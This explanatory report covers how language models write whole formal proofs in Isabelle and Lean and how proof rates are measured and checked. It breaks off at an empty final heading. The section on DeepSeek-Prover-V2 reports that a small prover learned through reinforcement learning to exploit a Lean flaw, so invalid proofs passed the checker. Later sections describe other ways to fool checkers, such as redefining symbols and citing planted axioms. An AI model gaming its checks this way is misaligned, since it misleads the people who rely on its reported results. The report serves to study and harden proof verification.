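# Whole-proof generation by language models: how proof rate is measured and compared across theorem-proving methods

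## Proof assistants and the ways language models write proofs

Whole-proof generation is a method of automated theorem proving in which a language model writes a complete formal proof in one go, and a program called a proof assistant then accepts or rejects it. Researchers usually score the method by its proof rate, the percentage of test theorems for which at least one of a fixed number of attempts is accepted. Developers of older automated methods also report the percentage of theorems proved, often on the same theorems, but these percentages are hard to compare directly because the methods use computation in different ways.

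### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, is software that lets people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and checks every inference. Isabelle, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are among the best known. Paulson (2025), in *50 years of proof assistants*, lists some of the larger projects: Georges Gonthier's proof of the Four Colour Theorem in Coq, the verification of the seL4 operating system kernel in Isabelle, and 260,000 lines of Isabelle for a security component that Amazon Web Services announced in December 2025. Such projects take a great deal of labour, which is why there is interest in having machines write the proofs. First and Ringer (2023), in *Baldur*, note that the correctness proof of CompCert, a C compiler verified in Coq, is more than three times as long as the compiler's code.

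Trust in the result depends on the kernel, the small core of the proof assistant that verifies each inference. Isabelle's kernel follows a design that Robin Milner introduced in the 1970s with Edinburgh LCF. In this design, "theorem" is a protected data type, and the rest of the program can produce a value of that type only by calling the kernel's rules of inference. If the kernel is correct, a faulty search procedure or nonsense from a language model can therefore waste time but cannot create a false theorem. Coq instead builds the full low-level proof, which an independent program can check again. Neither design protects against errors in the definitions or the theorem statement, and Paulson (2022) points out in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that such errors make the proof meaningless.

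### One lemma, two proofs

First and Ringer illustrate their system, Baldur, with a lemma called `fun_sum_commute`. It says that a function which respects addition can move inside a sum. If $f(0)=0$ and $f(x+y)=f(x)+f(y)$ for all $x$ and $y$, then for any function $g$ and any set $A$

$$f\Big(\sum_{a\in A} g(a)\Big)=\sum_{a\in A} f(g(a)).$$

The Isabelle version follows. The remarks between `(*` and `*)` are additions for the reader, and Isabelle ignores them.

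```
lemma fun_sum_commute:
  assumes "f 0 = 0"                         (* known as assms(1) *)
      and "⋀x y. f (x + y) = f x + f y"     (* known as assms(2) *)
  shows "f (sum g A) = (∑a∈A. f (g a))"     (* the claim *)
```

To prove this, the user types the statement, and Isabelle can then display the proof state, which lists the goals still to prove and the assumptions available for each. At first the only goal is the claim itself. The user enters a tactic, a command that changes or closes the current goal (Isabelle users mostly say "proof method"). Isabelle runs the tactic and displays the new state, and the user repeats this until no goals remain. Much of the work is examining the state after a failed attempt. In the tutorial *Programming and Proving in Isabelle/HOL*, Nipkow (2021) proves that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. He needs three auxiliary lemmas, which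 he finds by looking at the goals where the automatic tactic got stuck.

The human proof of `fun_sum_commute` stands in the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Utils*, a file of supporting lemmas in a large public collection of Isabelle developments:

```
proof (cases "finite A")                  (* A is finite or it is not *)
  case True
  thus ?thesis
  proof (induct A)                        (* finite: use induction *)
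    case empty
    thus ?case by (simp add: assms(1))    (* no elements: both sums are 0 *)
  next
    case step: (insert a A)               (* a new element a joins A *)
    show ?case by (simp add:
      sum.insert[OF step(1) step(2)]      (* split off the term for a *)
      assms(2)                            (* f respects addition *)
      step(3))                            (* the claim for the smaller set *)
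  qed
next
  case False                              (* infinite: both sums are 0 *)
  thus ?thesis by (simp add: assms(1))
qed
```

The tactic `simp` simplifies a goal by rewriting it with known equations, and `add:` supplies further equations. A fact that a proof uses is called a premise. Here, the premise `sum.insert`, from Isabelle's library, describes how a sum changes when the set gains one element. The infinite case needs little work because Isabelle defines the sum over an infinite set to be 0, which reduces the claim to $f(0)=0$.

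Baldur's model, given the lemma, produced this:

```
by (induct A rule: infinite_finite_induct)
   (simp_all add: assms)
```

This is also an induction, but with a special rule. As the library file *Theory Finite_Set* states it, `infinite_finite_induct` lets the user conclude that a property holds of every set after proving three things about it. Applied to the lemma, the rule leaves a proof state with three goals:

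- `infinite`: the claim for an arbitrary infinite set, which again shrinks to $f(0)=0$.
- `empty`: the claim for the empty set, which shrinks to the same equation.
- `insert`: the claim for $F\cup\{x\}$, where $F$ is finite, $x$ is not in $F$, and the claim already holds for $F$.

Only the `insert` goal takes any calculation. Splitting off the term for $x$, then using the additivity of $f$, then using the claim for $F$ gives

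$$f\Big(g(x)+\sum_{a\in F} g(a)\Big)=f(g(x))+f\Big(\sum_{a\in F} g(a)\Big)=f(g(x))+\sum_{a\in F} f(g(a)).$$

The tactic `simp_all` runs the simplifier on all three goals, with both assumptions of the lemma added, and closes them.

The two proofs contain the same mathematics. The model's version is shorter because one premise replaces both the human's case split and induction, and because the simplifier fills in the remaining details without a list of facts to use. The proof is neat but probably not original. Isabelle's own library proves another general fact about sums with exactly this rule followed by `simp_all`, and Baldur's training data drew on that library, so the pattern was very likely in the data.

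### Declarative and procedural proofs

The two proofs also differ in how much a reader can understand from the text alone. *A Synthesis of the Procedural and Declarative Styles of Interactive Theorem Proving* (Wiedijk, 2012) distinguishes two styles of proof. In the procedural style, the user enters a sequence of tactics and the system works out the intermediate statements. In the declarative style, the user writes the intermediate statements and the system fills the small gaps between them. Isar is Isabelle's language for declarative proofs. Nipkow compares procedural scripts to assembly language and Isar proofs to structured programs with comments, and says that an Isar proof is readable without running it because the author has to state what is being proved at each point.

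The difference between declarative and procedural proofs matters for whole-proof generation because the model never sees a proof state. The text of a declarative proof contains much of the information a state would give, since each intermediate claim the model writes is also what it has to prove next. With a procedural script, the model would have to work out which goals each tactic leaves. First and Ringer rely on this argument when they remove from their training data the proof states, which make up most of the text in the original dataset. They say that this is not necessarily a problem for Isabelle, whereas people typically cannot follow a Coq proof without having Coq regenerate the states. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) draw the same connection more broadly in *ProofAug*. They say that researchers working with mainly procedural systems such as Metamath and HOL Light had models generate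 single steps, while the declarative proofs common in Isabelle and Lean 4 made it possible to generate whole proofs.

The argument is reasonable, but it describes a tendency, and some Isabelle proofs are exceptions. *Selene* (2024), a study of automated proof for the seL4 verification, reports that most of the seL4 proofs, which are written in Isabelle, are procedural. The model's proof of `fun_sum_commute` is also an exception, because it states no intermediate claim and includes none of the three goals listed above. A reader who does not know the induction rule would have to run the first tactic to find out what the second one proves. Nipkow's tutorial defines `by` as shorthand for an ordinary procedural tactic script.

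The model probably succeeded without seeing the goals because it did not need to know them exactly. `simp_all` can prove any similar goal, so a rough idea of what would be left was enough. Harrison, in *Proof Style*, called the line between declarative and procedural proofs notoriously hard to make sharp, and suggested that a good declarative style depends on strong automation. It seems, then, that a model can write a whole proof without seeing the goals if the text records them or if the tactics work without exact knowledge of them. Isabelle offers a good deal of both, so a proof rate obtained there may not carry over to a system with less of either.

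### Hammers, step-level search and whole-proof generation

The methods that later comparisons set side by side differ most visibly in how often they consult the proof assistant.

A hammer is a tool that sends the current goal, with a selection of possibly relevant premises from the library, to external automated provers. If they find a proof, the hammer rebuilds it inside the proof assistant, which checks it. Isabelle's hammer, Sledgehammer, is strong at premise selection, which means choosing the facts a proof needs from a large library. The Archive of Formal Proofs alone holds more than 200,000 theorems (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022, *Thor*), far too many for a language model of that time to take in as text. First and Ringer observe that Sledgehammer cannot by default prove `fun_sum_commute` because the proof requires induction.

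In step-level search, a language model receives the current proof state as text and proposes a single step. The proof assistant runs the step, and the new state goes back to the model for the next proposal. Since many proposals fail or don't lead to a complete proof, the program keeps a list of partial proofs and extends the most promising, usually the one whose steps have the highest probability under the model. On the example lemma, the program might try several first steps before the special induction rule yields three manageable goals, and only then would the model propose a tactic to close them. Thor, by Jiang and colleagues, is a step-level search in which the model can choose to call Sledgehammer as a step.

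In whole-proof generation, the model receives the theorem statement, sometimes with the text that precedes it in the file, and samples a complete proof. The proof assistant checks each attempt once, after the model has finished. This makes the system simpler and lets generation run in large batches on specialised hardware while checking runs separately on ordinary processors. However, the model gets no warning when it makes a mistake partway through. In another attempt at `fun_sum_commute`, Baldur's model began a plain induction on $A$ without first separating the finite case from the infinite one. Isabelle stopped at the first line because it could not determine which induction rule to use, so the attempt failed regardless of the later lines. A step-level search would have discarded that opening after a single command. Other systems lie between these approaches. ProofAug, for instance, starts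 from a complete proof written by a model and uses automated tools to replace the parts that fail.

### Two percentages

This report refers repeatedly to three collections of test theorems. PISA consists of Isabelle theorems from the Archive of Formal Proofs, many of them about software and hardware as well as mathematics. miniF2F contains 488 problems at the level of high-school mathematics competitions, stated in several proof assistants and split evenly between validation and testing. PutnamBench contains formalised problems from the Putnam competition for university students.

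First and Ringer report that Baldur proves up to 47.9% of theorems from PISA and that Thor proves 57.0%, but they note that comparing such provers is hard in general. For these results, Baldur could try 64 complete proofs per theorem. Thor could query a much smaller model up to 300 times, asking for a single step each time, and could also use Sledgehammer along the way. There is no obvious way to convert one budget into the other, so it is unclear what the difference between the two proof rates means.

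## How a model generates and submits a whole proof

Baldur samples several proofs of a theorem and checks each one, and later whole-proof systems followed this pattern. *Guided Proof Search Using Large Language Models and Lemma Extraction in Coq* cites Baldur as the precedent for a similar procedure in Coq. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses the same procedure and checks the proofs with Lean's type checker. The Lean provers after Baldur kept this procedure and mostly changed the training.

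### Training on human proofs

Earlier datasets for machine-learned theorem proving consisted of single proof steps, each with the proof state before it. First and Ringer removed the states and joined the steps of each proof, so that one training example pairs a theorem statement with its complete human proof. For `fun_sum_commute`, the input would be the statement, and the target would be the long human proof with its case split.

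They fine-tuned Minerva, a language model that Google had already trained on mathematical text, in versions with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Given a statement $x$, the model learns to predict each token $y_t$ of the human proof, a token being a symbol or a fragment of a word. Training lowers the quantity

$$L=-\sum_{t}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

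which gets smaller as the model gives the human's text a higher probability. Isabelle plays no part in this calculation. The model therefore gets no credit during training for a different proof that Isabelle would accept, such as the two-line induction it later found for `fun_sum_commute`.

Minerva can handle 2,048 tokens at once, and First and Ringer reserved 1,536 of them for the input and 512 for the proof. They cut overlong inputs on the left, to keep the theorem statement at the end, and overlong proofs on the right. They fine-tuned for up to 100,000 steps of 32 examples each. After 50,000 to 70,000 steps the model began to overfit, still improving on the training proofs but not on new ones, so they used versions saved just before that point. The training set had about 174,000 theorems, so by then the model had gone through each human proof roughly ten times.

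### Sampling, checking and counting

For each test theorem, First and Ringer draw 16 or 64 proofs. The model writes a proof one token at a time and picks each token at random according to its probabilities, with two settings that control the randomness. The first limits the choice to the 40 likeliest tokens. The second, the temperature $T$, makes the choice more or less even. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, the program picks it with probability

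$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_{j} p_j^{1/T}},$$

where the sum runs over the 40 candidates. Suppose one token is four times as likely as another. At $T=1$ the program picks it four times as often, and at $T=0.5$ sixteen times as often. At $T=0$ the program always takes the likeliest token, so 64 attempts would give 64 copies of one proof.

The best temperature depends on the number of attempts. A single attempt should be the model's best guess, but with 64 attempts, a few strange proofs are acceptable if the samples differ enough. First and Ringer therefore tuned the temperature separately for each number of samples in one experiment, trying values from 0.0 to 1.4 in steps of 0.2. The model still often wrote the same proof several times, so 64 samples usually contain fewer than 64 different proofs.

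Sampling stops at 256 tokens, half the length allowed in training. First and Ringer report that this saves computation with little loss, because most successful proofs are short. Isabelle then loads the theorem's original context, including its definitions and earlier lemmas, and runs the sampled proof in place of the human one. The theorem counts as proved if Isabelle accepts at least one sample.

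The proof rates on the 6,336 PISA test theorems were:

| Model | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, statement only | 34.8% | 40.7% |
| 8B, with preceding file text | 40.9% | 47.5% |
| 62B, with preceding file text | 42.2% | 47.9% |

Sampling four times as many proofs raises the proof rate by about six percentage points in every row. Including the preceding file text raises it by about as much. With that text, the 8B model proves as many theorems in 16 attempts as it does in 64 without it.

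*Automating the Formal Verification of Software* (First, 2023), a doctoral dissertation from May 2023, later gave the same rates for this work. *Fine-tuning and Prompting LLMs for Proof Synthesis and Repair* (First, Ringer and Brun, 2023), a poster from that October, repeats the 47.5%.

Neither the original paper nor the dissertation specifies which theorems First and Ringer used to tune the temperature. If they used the test theorems, the reported rates are slightly too high, because luck accounts for part of the best setting's lead over the other seven. The effect is probably small, because a proof rate near 40% on 6,336 theorems has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. Picking the best of eight equally good settings would then inflate the rate by less than one point on average. The comparison between the table's rows looks even less affected, since the dissertation's plot of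 these three models labels every curve with temperature 0.8.

### What the preceding file text adds

The added text is what precedes the theorem in its file: definitions, comments, and earlier theorems with their proofs. Most of this text is proofs. First and Ringer take up to 50 preceding statements and remove the earliest text until the input fits. This takes almost no engineering but gives the model only a small fraction of the premises that the proof could use.

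To find out why it helps, they drew five theorems at random from those that the 8B model proved with the text and not without it. In three of the five, the model had copied or adapted a nearby proof. One of these theorems comes from a development about the interpretation of logical expressions. The model's proof was:

```
apply (rule Interp.cases)                   (* split into cases *)
by (auto simp add: InterpExprWellDefined)   (* finish, using this lemma *)
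```

The lemma just before it in the file has exactly this proof. The human proof of the new theorem is the same except that it ends in plain `by auto`, so the model had copied a premise that the proof did not need. In another case, the human proof was an induction with a nested case split. The model instead repeated the neighbouring lemma's proof almost word for word, and Isabelle accepted it.

The remaining two cases are less clear. In one, the model found a proof that was shorter than the human's and did not appear in the text. In the other, it used the premise `subst_eta_expand`, which the human proof also used but the text did not contain. The model may have learned this name in training or guessed it from the theorem's own name, `subst_Aeta_expand`. It may also have borrowed the form of its proof from the neighbouring proofs, which end in `by transfer simp`, and added the premise.

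Five cases are too few to estimate how common copying is, as First and Ringer acknowledge. But these cases suggest that much of the gain of almost seven points depends on having similar proofs nearby. Someone extending an existing Isabelle file has such proofs. A standalone competition problem has no nearby proofs to copy from, so one shouldn't expect the same gain there.

### The effect of model size

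The 62B model has almost eight times as many parameters as the 8B model, but its proof rate is only 1.3 percentage points higher with 16 samples and 0.4 points higher (about 25 theorems) with 64. First and Ringer concluded that performance improves with scale, but cautioned that they could not tune the larger model as carefully because of its cost. In her dissertation, First weakened the conclusion to "improves somewhat".

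The weaker wording fits the evidence better. In the same dissertation, First describes training Passport, a step-level prover for Coq, 20 times with the same code and data. The models proved between 11.6% and 12.0% of their test theorems. That spread came from uncontrolled randomness in the hardware and software, and it is as large as the gap between the two Baldur models at 64 samples. Passport and Baldur differ too much for the comparison to be conclusive, but it makes a gap of 0.4 points weak evidence about the effect of model size.

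Combining different models seems to prove more theorems than using a single model. The 20 Passport models together proved 14.5% of the theorems, compared with an average of 11.9% individually. An ensemble of ten differently fine-tuned Baldur models proved 58.0% of the PISA theorems, about ten percentage points more than the best single model, though presumably with more samples in total.

### Reasoning before the proof

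Most of the well-known whole-proof systems since 2025 write proofs in Lean. They include DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025), Kimina-Prover, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Pythagoras-Prover. Unlike Baldur, these models usually reason at length in ordinary language before they write the formal proof. The checker runs only the proof. The reasoning probably makes up for some of the disadvantage of not seeing proof states, since the model can write down what it expects to have left to prove before it commits to a tactic. It also makes each attempt far longer. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's training allowed up to 32,768 tokens per attempt, compared with Baldur's 256.

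DeepSeek-Prover-V2 can be prompted either to write a short proof directly or to reason first. Ren and colleagues used the direct prompt to produce much of the training data, because short proofs take less time to generate and check.

Human Lean proofs rarely come with the thoughts that led to them, so the developers had to produce examples of reasoning in some other way. Ren and colleagues did so by splitting theorems into subgoals. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, to think through a theorem in ordinary language and then write a Lean outline of the proof. The following outline is an invented example, simpler than the problems they used:

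```
theorem prod_le_one (a b : ℝ) (h : a + b = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 := by
  have h1 : b = 2 - a := by sorry          -- solve for b
  have h2 : 0 ≤ (a - 1)^2 := by sorry      -- a square is never negative
  have h3 : a * (2 - a) ≤ 1 := by sorry    -- rearrange h2
  rw [h1]                                  -- replace b in the claim
  exact h3
```

Each `have` states an intermediate claim, and `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A smaller prover with 7 billion parameters then tries to replace each `sorry`. When it works on `h3`, it may use `h1` and `h2` as assumptions, which reduces `h3` to multiplying out a square. Once it has proved every subgoal, a program combines the proofs into a complete proof of the original theorem.

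For the reasoning examples, Ren and colleagues kept only theorems that the small prover could not prove in one go but could prove in pieces. They appended each assembled formal proof to the reasoning from which DeepSeek-V3 had derived the outline, which gave them a few hundred examples. They also used the subgoals as separate training problems, both with and without the earlier subgoals as assumptions.

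According to Ren and colleagues, the developers of Kimina-Prover worked in the opposite direction, starting from complete formal proofs with matching informal ones and having general-purpose models write reasoning that would lead from one to the other. *Prover Agent* (2025) lists the resulting 72-billion-parameter model, which the developers trained further by reinforcement learning, and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from it (trained to imitate its output).

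In all of this the subgoals belong to training. At test time, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes its reasoning and its proof in one pass.

### Learning from the checker

Baldur's proof-writing model learned only from human proofs. The later provers also learn from their own proofs, using Lean to select the correct ones. A training problem then needs only a formal statement, and a correct proof is useful for training however much it differs from a human's.

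The simpler version of this is expert iteration. The current model attempts problems that earlier versions failed to solve. The developers add every proof that Lean accepts to the training data and train the next version on the enlarged set. Ren and colleagues trained the quick mode of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 this way.

For the reasoning mode they added reinforcement learning, which also uses the failures. In each round the model writes 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, 8,192 in total. A proof earns a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each proof with the other attempts at the same problem. In its usual form, attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives the score

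$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{32})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{32})}.$$

Training raises the probability of the text in attempts with positive scores and lowers it for attempts with negative scores. If 8 of the 32 proofs pass, each of them scores about $+1.73$ and each failure about $-0.58$. If all the attempts pass or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Ren and colleagues therefore chose problems that the model found hard but could sometimes solve. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) drew eight attempts per problem and kept only the problems on which one to five attempts succeeded.

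The reward depends only on the finished proof, so a model can earn it with reasoning that has little to do with what it submits. Ren and colleagues observed that DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs often departed from the plan in its reasoning. Early in training they added a second reward that penalised proofs for leaving out the planned intermediate claims, and they report that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems. A single 0 or 1 also doesn't show where a long proof went wrong. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) instead uses Lean's feedback on the individual tactics of a whole proof.

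The gain from reinforcement learning seems to depend on the training that precedes it. Leang and colleagues found only modest gains over their supervised model, and they suggest that their supervised data was good enough to leave little room for improvement. That is plausible, but they also made only one pass through the reinforcement-learning problems, with few attempts at each, so a longer run might have added more.

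### Making the training problems

A model needs many formal statements of suitable difficulty to learn from the checker. Leang and colleagues had a model translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, translated the statements back to catch errors, and had Goedel-Prover-V2 attempt two proofs of each. They kept a statement if Lean accepted at least one proof. They also sorted the errors behind the rejected cases, which included goals left open at the end of the proof, tactics that failed on a particular piece of algebra, and references to theorems that do not exist. A language model then wrote easier versions of the failed problems, each aimed at the step that had caused the failure.

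They trained on the resulting collection of about 800,000 examples, from easy to hard. To save computation, they limited each example to 8,192 tokens. If the reasoning and proof together exceeded this limit, they kept only the proof, and if the proof alone was too long, they discarded the example. They report that this worked nearly as well as training on the full texts.

Leang and colleagues then had another model rewrite each statement in five ways, for instance by generalising it or proposing a useful lemma, and Pythagoras-Prover wrote one proof for each new statement. Running Lean on all of these proofs would have taken too much computation, so a program checked only that each proof referred to the right statement. When the team later tested 2,000 of them with Lean, 87.8% passed, so about one in eight of the added training proofs is wrong. The team accepted this risk because unverified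 examples of this kind had helped in programming tasks. The errors can weaken the model, but they can't directly raise its proof rate, because Lean still checks every proof in the test.

*Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a related approach called scaffolded data synthesis, which adds artificial theorems of increasing difficulty to the training set. Its developers also averaged the parameters of different versions of the model. According to *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), a paper on a system built around these models, the averaging is meant to counter a loss of diversity. That loss matters under this way of scoring because a model that writes nearly the same proof every time gains little from further attempts.

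Goedel-Prover-V2 can work the same way as Baldur. Its developers also trained it to read Lean's error messages and revise a failed proof, much as First and Ringer did with a separate repair model. In that mode, an attempt includes feedback from the proof assistant.

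## What the checker accepts as a proof

A reported proof rate depends on the program that checks the proofs. The proof assistant does most of the checking, but researchers choose which commands a proof may contain, how long the check may run and how to interpret the proof assistant's output. These choices can change a score by several percentage points and can reverse the ranking of two models.

### Placeholders and time limits

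When First and Ringer checked Baldur's proofs, they discarded any that contained the Isabelle commands `sorry` or `oops`. Both commands let a user move on without finishing a proof. Isabelle treats the theorem as proved after `sorry`, but does not record it after `oops`. Neither command causes an error, so a checker that only looked for errors would accept the single word `sorry` as a proof of any statement, true or false.

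First and Ringer also gave each proof step 10 seconds to run. Some limit is necessary because a tactic can run forever, but a correct proof with one slow step counts as a failure, even if it might pass on a faster processor. Baldur's short proof of `fun_sum_commute` is a single `by` command, so the induction and the simplification of all three goals probably share one 10-second allowance, while each command in the longer human proof gets its own. This makes no difference for an easy lemma, but on harder theorems it favours proofs that do a little at each step. Because the limit can only reject proofs, it can lower Baldur's 47.9% proof rate but not raise it.

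Whether a proof passes can depend on the checker's memory as much as on its time limit. On Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum, several users re-ran the miniF2F proofs that Ren and colleagues had released for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. One of the theorems states that exactly 11 positive integers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. The model's proof makes Lean compute the answer, which took minutes and about 17.8 GB of memory. The check never finished on a laptop with 16 GB, but the proof passed on a machine with more memory. Another proof failed only because a user had restored Lean's default limit on computation, which the released file switches off.

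### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 case

In May 2025, users of the Lean forum found several invalid proofs that DeepSeek's checker had accepted. First and Ringer, however, argue that an incorrect formal proof cannot pass, because the proof assistant is "an absolute oracle" for its correctness. They contrast this with automatic program repair, in which a change to a program can pass all the tests and still be wrong.

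Ren and colleagues reported a surprising result. The 7-billion-parameter version of their model solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671-billion-parameter version had not, which raised the total from 49 to 62. The small model did this without reasoning first. It solved 23 problems that way and only 11 when it reasoned, although reasoning gave better results on miniF2F and on a set of undergraduate textbook problems. Ren and colleagues attributed the success to a technique that the small model had discovered through reinforcement learning. The day after the release, a forum user pointed out that the two examples printed in the paper hardly proved anything.

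One of them was a 2005 Putnam problem about an $n\times n$ matrix whose entries are all $1$ or $-1$ and whose rows are mutually orthogonal. The task is to show that $ab\le n$ if some $a\times b$ submatrix contains only 1s. The model only rewrote $ab\le n$ in slightly different notation and then called `apply?`. This command, meant for people who are still working on a proof, searches the library for theorems that would help with the current goal. If none of them finishes the goal, Lean prints a list of suggestions and fills the gap with the same placeholder that `sorry` leaves. Lean should then warn that the proof is incomplete.

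In Lean 4.9.0, which Ren and colleagues used, a certain kind of type error in the same proof could make Lean drop the theorem without printing either the error or this warning. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, traces the flaw to Lean's front end, which translates the user's text into the form that the kernel checks. The kernel never received these theorems. DeepSeek's checker apparently relied on Lean's messages, so it accepted the proofs. Rute counts at least three invalid proofs accepted this way: one in the validation half of miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, both from the small model.

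First and Ringer's claim is therefore right about the kernel, unless the kernel has a bug, but wrong about the checker as a whole. Their ban on `sorry` and `oops` already implied this, since it rejects text that Isabelle processes without an error. The `oops` command closely parallels the DeepSeek case, because in both the proof assistant reports no error but produces no theorem.

The flaw had little effect on DeepSeek's main results. The miniF2F test score did not change, and the validation score fell from 222 to 221 of 244 problems. George Tsoukalas, who runs the PutnamBench leaderboard, reported on the forum that all 49 of the large model's proofs had passed a stricter check. He lowered the count to 47 only because two of the formal statements were much easier than the original problems. Ren and colleagues later revised their paper to acknowledge that the small model had used the flaw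 on several PutnamBench problems.

Rute also worked out which standard checks would have exposed the three proofs. Any check that looks up the theorem by name would have exposed them. Requesting the theorem's axioms produces an error saying that no such theorem exists, and comparing the file with a reference statement shows that the theorem is missing. Compiling the files would not have revealed the problem, because Lean printed no error. Rerunning the kernel on the stored proofs would also have missed it, because Lean had stored nothing for these theorems.

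Listing the axioms is not enough on its own, however. While investigating the case, Thomas Zhu, another participant in the forum thread, found a different flaw in Lean 4.19. For a certain kind of broken theorem, it returned an empty list of axioms, as if the proof were complete. Lean 4.19 did still print an error when compiling the file, so someone who both compiled the proofs and listed their axioms would have caught both flaws.

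### Levels of checking in Lean

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four levels of checking, each adding to the protection of the one before. It distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends the highest level of checking for them.

| Check | What it rules out | What the user still has to trust |
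|---|---|---|
| Compile without errors or warnings | Unfinished proofs, `sorry` in the theorem itself, honest bugs in tactics | Earlier lemmas, imported libraries and any axioms they add |
| List the axioms | `sorry` in any lemma the proof depends on, extra axioms | The honesty of the imported libraries' authors |
| Replay the proofs through the kernel | Theorems that reached Lean's records without a kernel check | The format of the compiled files, and that no code changed the meaning of the statement |
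| Compare with a trusted statement, using several kernels | Altered statements, forbidden axioms, bugs in a single kernel | Lean's logic, the comparison tool, and the trusted statement |

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three, including the axiom of choice. Lean also treats `sorry` as an axiom, so the list of axioms a proof uses reveals a placeholder even if the word `sorry` never appears in the proof's text. Searching the text for the word, as First and Ringer did in Isabelle, would have missed the placeholder that `apply?` left.

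Extra axioms can come from the test file as well as from the model. If a file asks for a proof of a statement that it also declares as an axiom, a model can "prove" the statement by citing the axiom. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports an automatic search for such problems in several Lean benchmarks. The search flagged 199 unproved axioms or placeholders in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with its prover.

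A tool called `lean4checker` replays the proofs. It reads the theorems and proofs that Lean saved during compilation and sends them through the kernel again. This catches errors in how Lean tracks what the kernel has checked, as well as code that records a theorem without a check.

The highest level uses a tool called `comparator`. The researcher first writes a trusted file that contains the theorem statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The solver, who may be a model, submits a second file with the same theorem and a proof. `comparator` compiles the submission in a sandbox, so that code hidden in the file cannot interfere with the rest of the computer, and exports the finished proof. The remaining checks take place outside the sandbox:

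- The statement has to match the trusted one exactly, including every definition it uses.
- The proof may use only the axioms that the researcher has permitted.
- The kernel has to accept the proof. In the strictest setting, several independently written kernels all have to accept it.

The statement needs checking too, because redefining a symbol can change what it means. A forum user wrote a file that redefined the square-root symbol to return its input unchanged, and then proved that $2=\sqrt{2}$. The proof is valid because the theorem now means only $2=2$. SafeVerify, an older tool that also works from a reference statement, rejected the file because its theorem did not match the original. A model can use this trick only if it may write text before the theorem, which some benchmarks allow so that the model can add its own lemmas.

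Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that `comparator` does not address the flaw that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 exploited. This is hard to reconcile with the tool's requirement that a submission contain a matching theorem. When forum users tried two older tools that make a similar comparison, both tools reported that the theorem was missing.

Even at this level, the checks would miss a bug that affects every kernel. None of them can establish that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, so *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) grades a proof's technical status separately from its faithfulness to the original claim.

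### Native evaluation

Some proofs consist mainly of calculation, which the kernel does slowly, as with the proof about numbers with three divisors. Lean offers a shortcut called native evaluation, which users usually invoke with the tactic `native_decide`. Lean compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it, and adds the result as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without repeating the calculation.

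`native_decide` can be far faster, but the proof then also depends on Lean's compiler and on the optimised code that libraries substitute for some definitions. If the compiled code gives an answer that the kernel would not, a user can prove something false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that such bugs have already led to proofs of `False`, from which every statement follows. They recommend that benchmarks forbid `native_decide` or restrict it carefully. The Lean Language Reference is more lenient about established tactics that use native evaluation internally, on the grounds that the additional code is fixed and experts have vetted it.

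The list of axioms shows whether a proof uses native evaluation. Up to Lean 4.28, every such proof listed the same general axiom, which amounts to trusting the compiler, and neither `lean4checker` nor `comparator` could check the proof. Since Lean 4.29, each native calculation has its own axiom, so a reader can see which results are assumed without proof.

Reasonable people can disagree about whether to allow native evaluation. A proof that uses it differs from one that contains `sorry`, because a computer did carry out the calculation and the answer is very probably correct. But the kernel has not verified every inference.

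### An audit of released proofs

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, 2026) audited the proofs that the developers of three Lean provers had released. It examined 635 miniF2F proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from the 72-billion-parameter Kimina-Prover. It checked each proof against the version of Lean's mathematical library that the prover's developers had used, and listed the axioms the proof depends on.

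All 635 proofs passed a test that permits native evaluation. All 438 DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the 197 Kimina proofs also passed a stricter test that forbids it. The 11 that failed were the only proofs that used `native_decide`.

DeepSeek's perfect result almost certainly comes from a corrected release of its proofs, so it does not show that the original release was sound. The original contained 439 proofs, 217 for the test problems and 222 for the validation problems, including an invalid one that forum users found in May 2025. In August 2025, a participant in the forum thread noticed that DeepSeek had replaced the file and removed the invalid proof. Removing it leaves 438 proofs, the number that Yang and colleagues audited.

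The invalid proof seems more likely to have come from the small, 7-billion-parameter prover than from the large model. Ren and colleagues obtained 220 of the 222 validation proofs during training by having the small prover fill in the steps of a larger model's outline. The large model added only two, both in a different category from the invalid proof. The same participant had suspected that the large model wrote the invalid proof, which would mean that it had learned to exploit the flaw too.

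Yang and colleagues could not audit Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F proofs because the released files contained only the problem statements, with `sorry` where the proofs should be. This is not evidence that the reported score is wrong, but an outsider who wants to check it has to run the model again. Vamshi and Yang (2026) did so with the 8-billion-parameter version in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*. They listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled and found no hidden placeholders. This result is reassuring about the model, but it cannot confirm the proofs behind the original score.

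### How much the rules change a score

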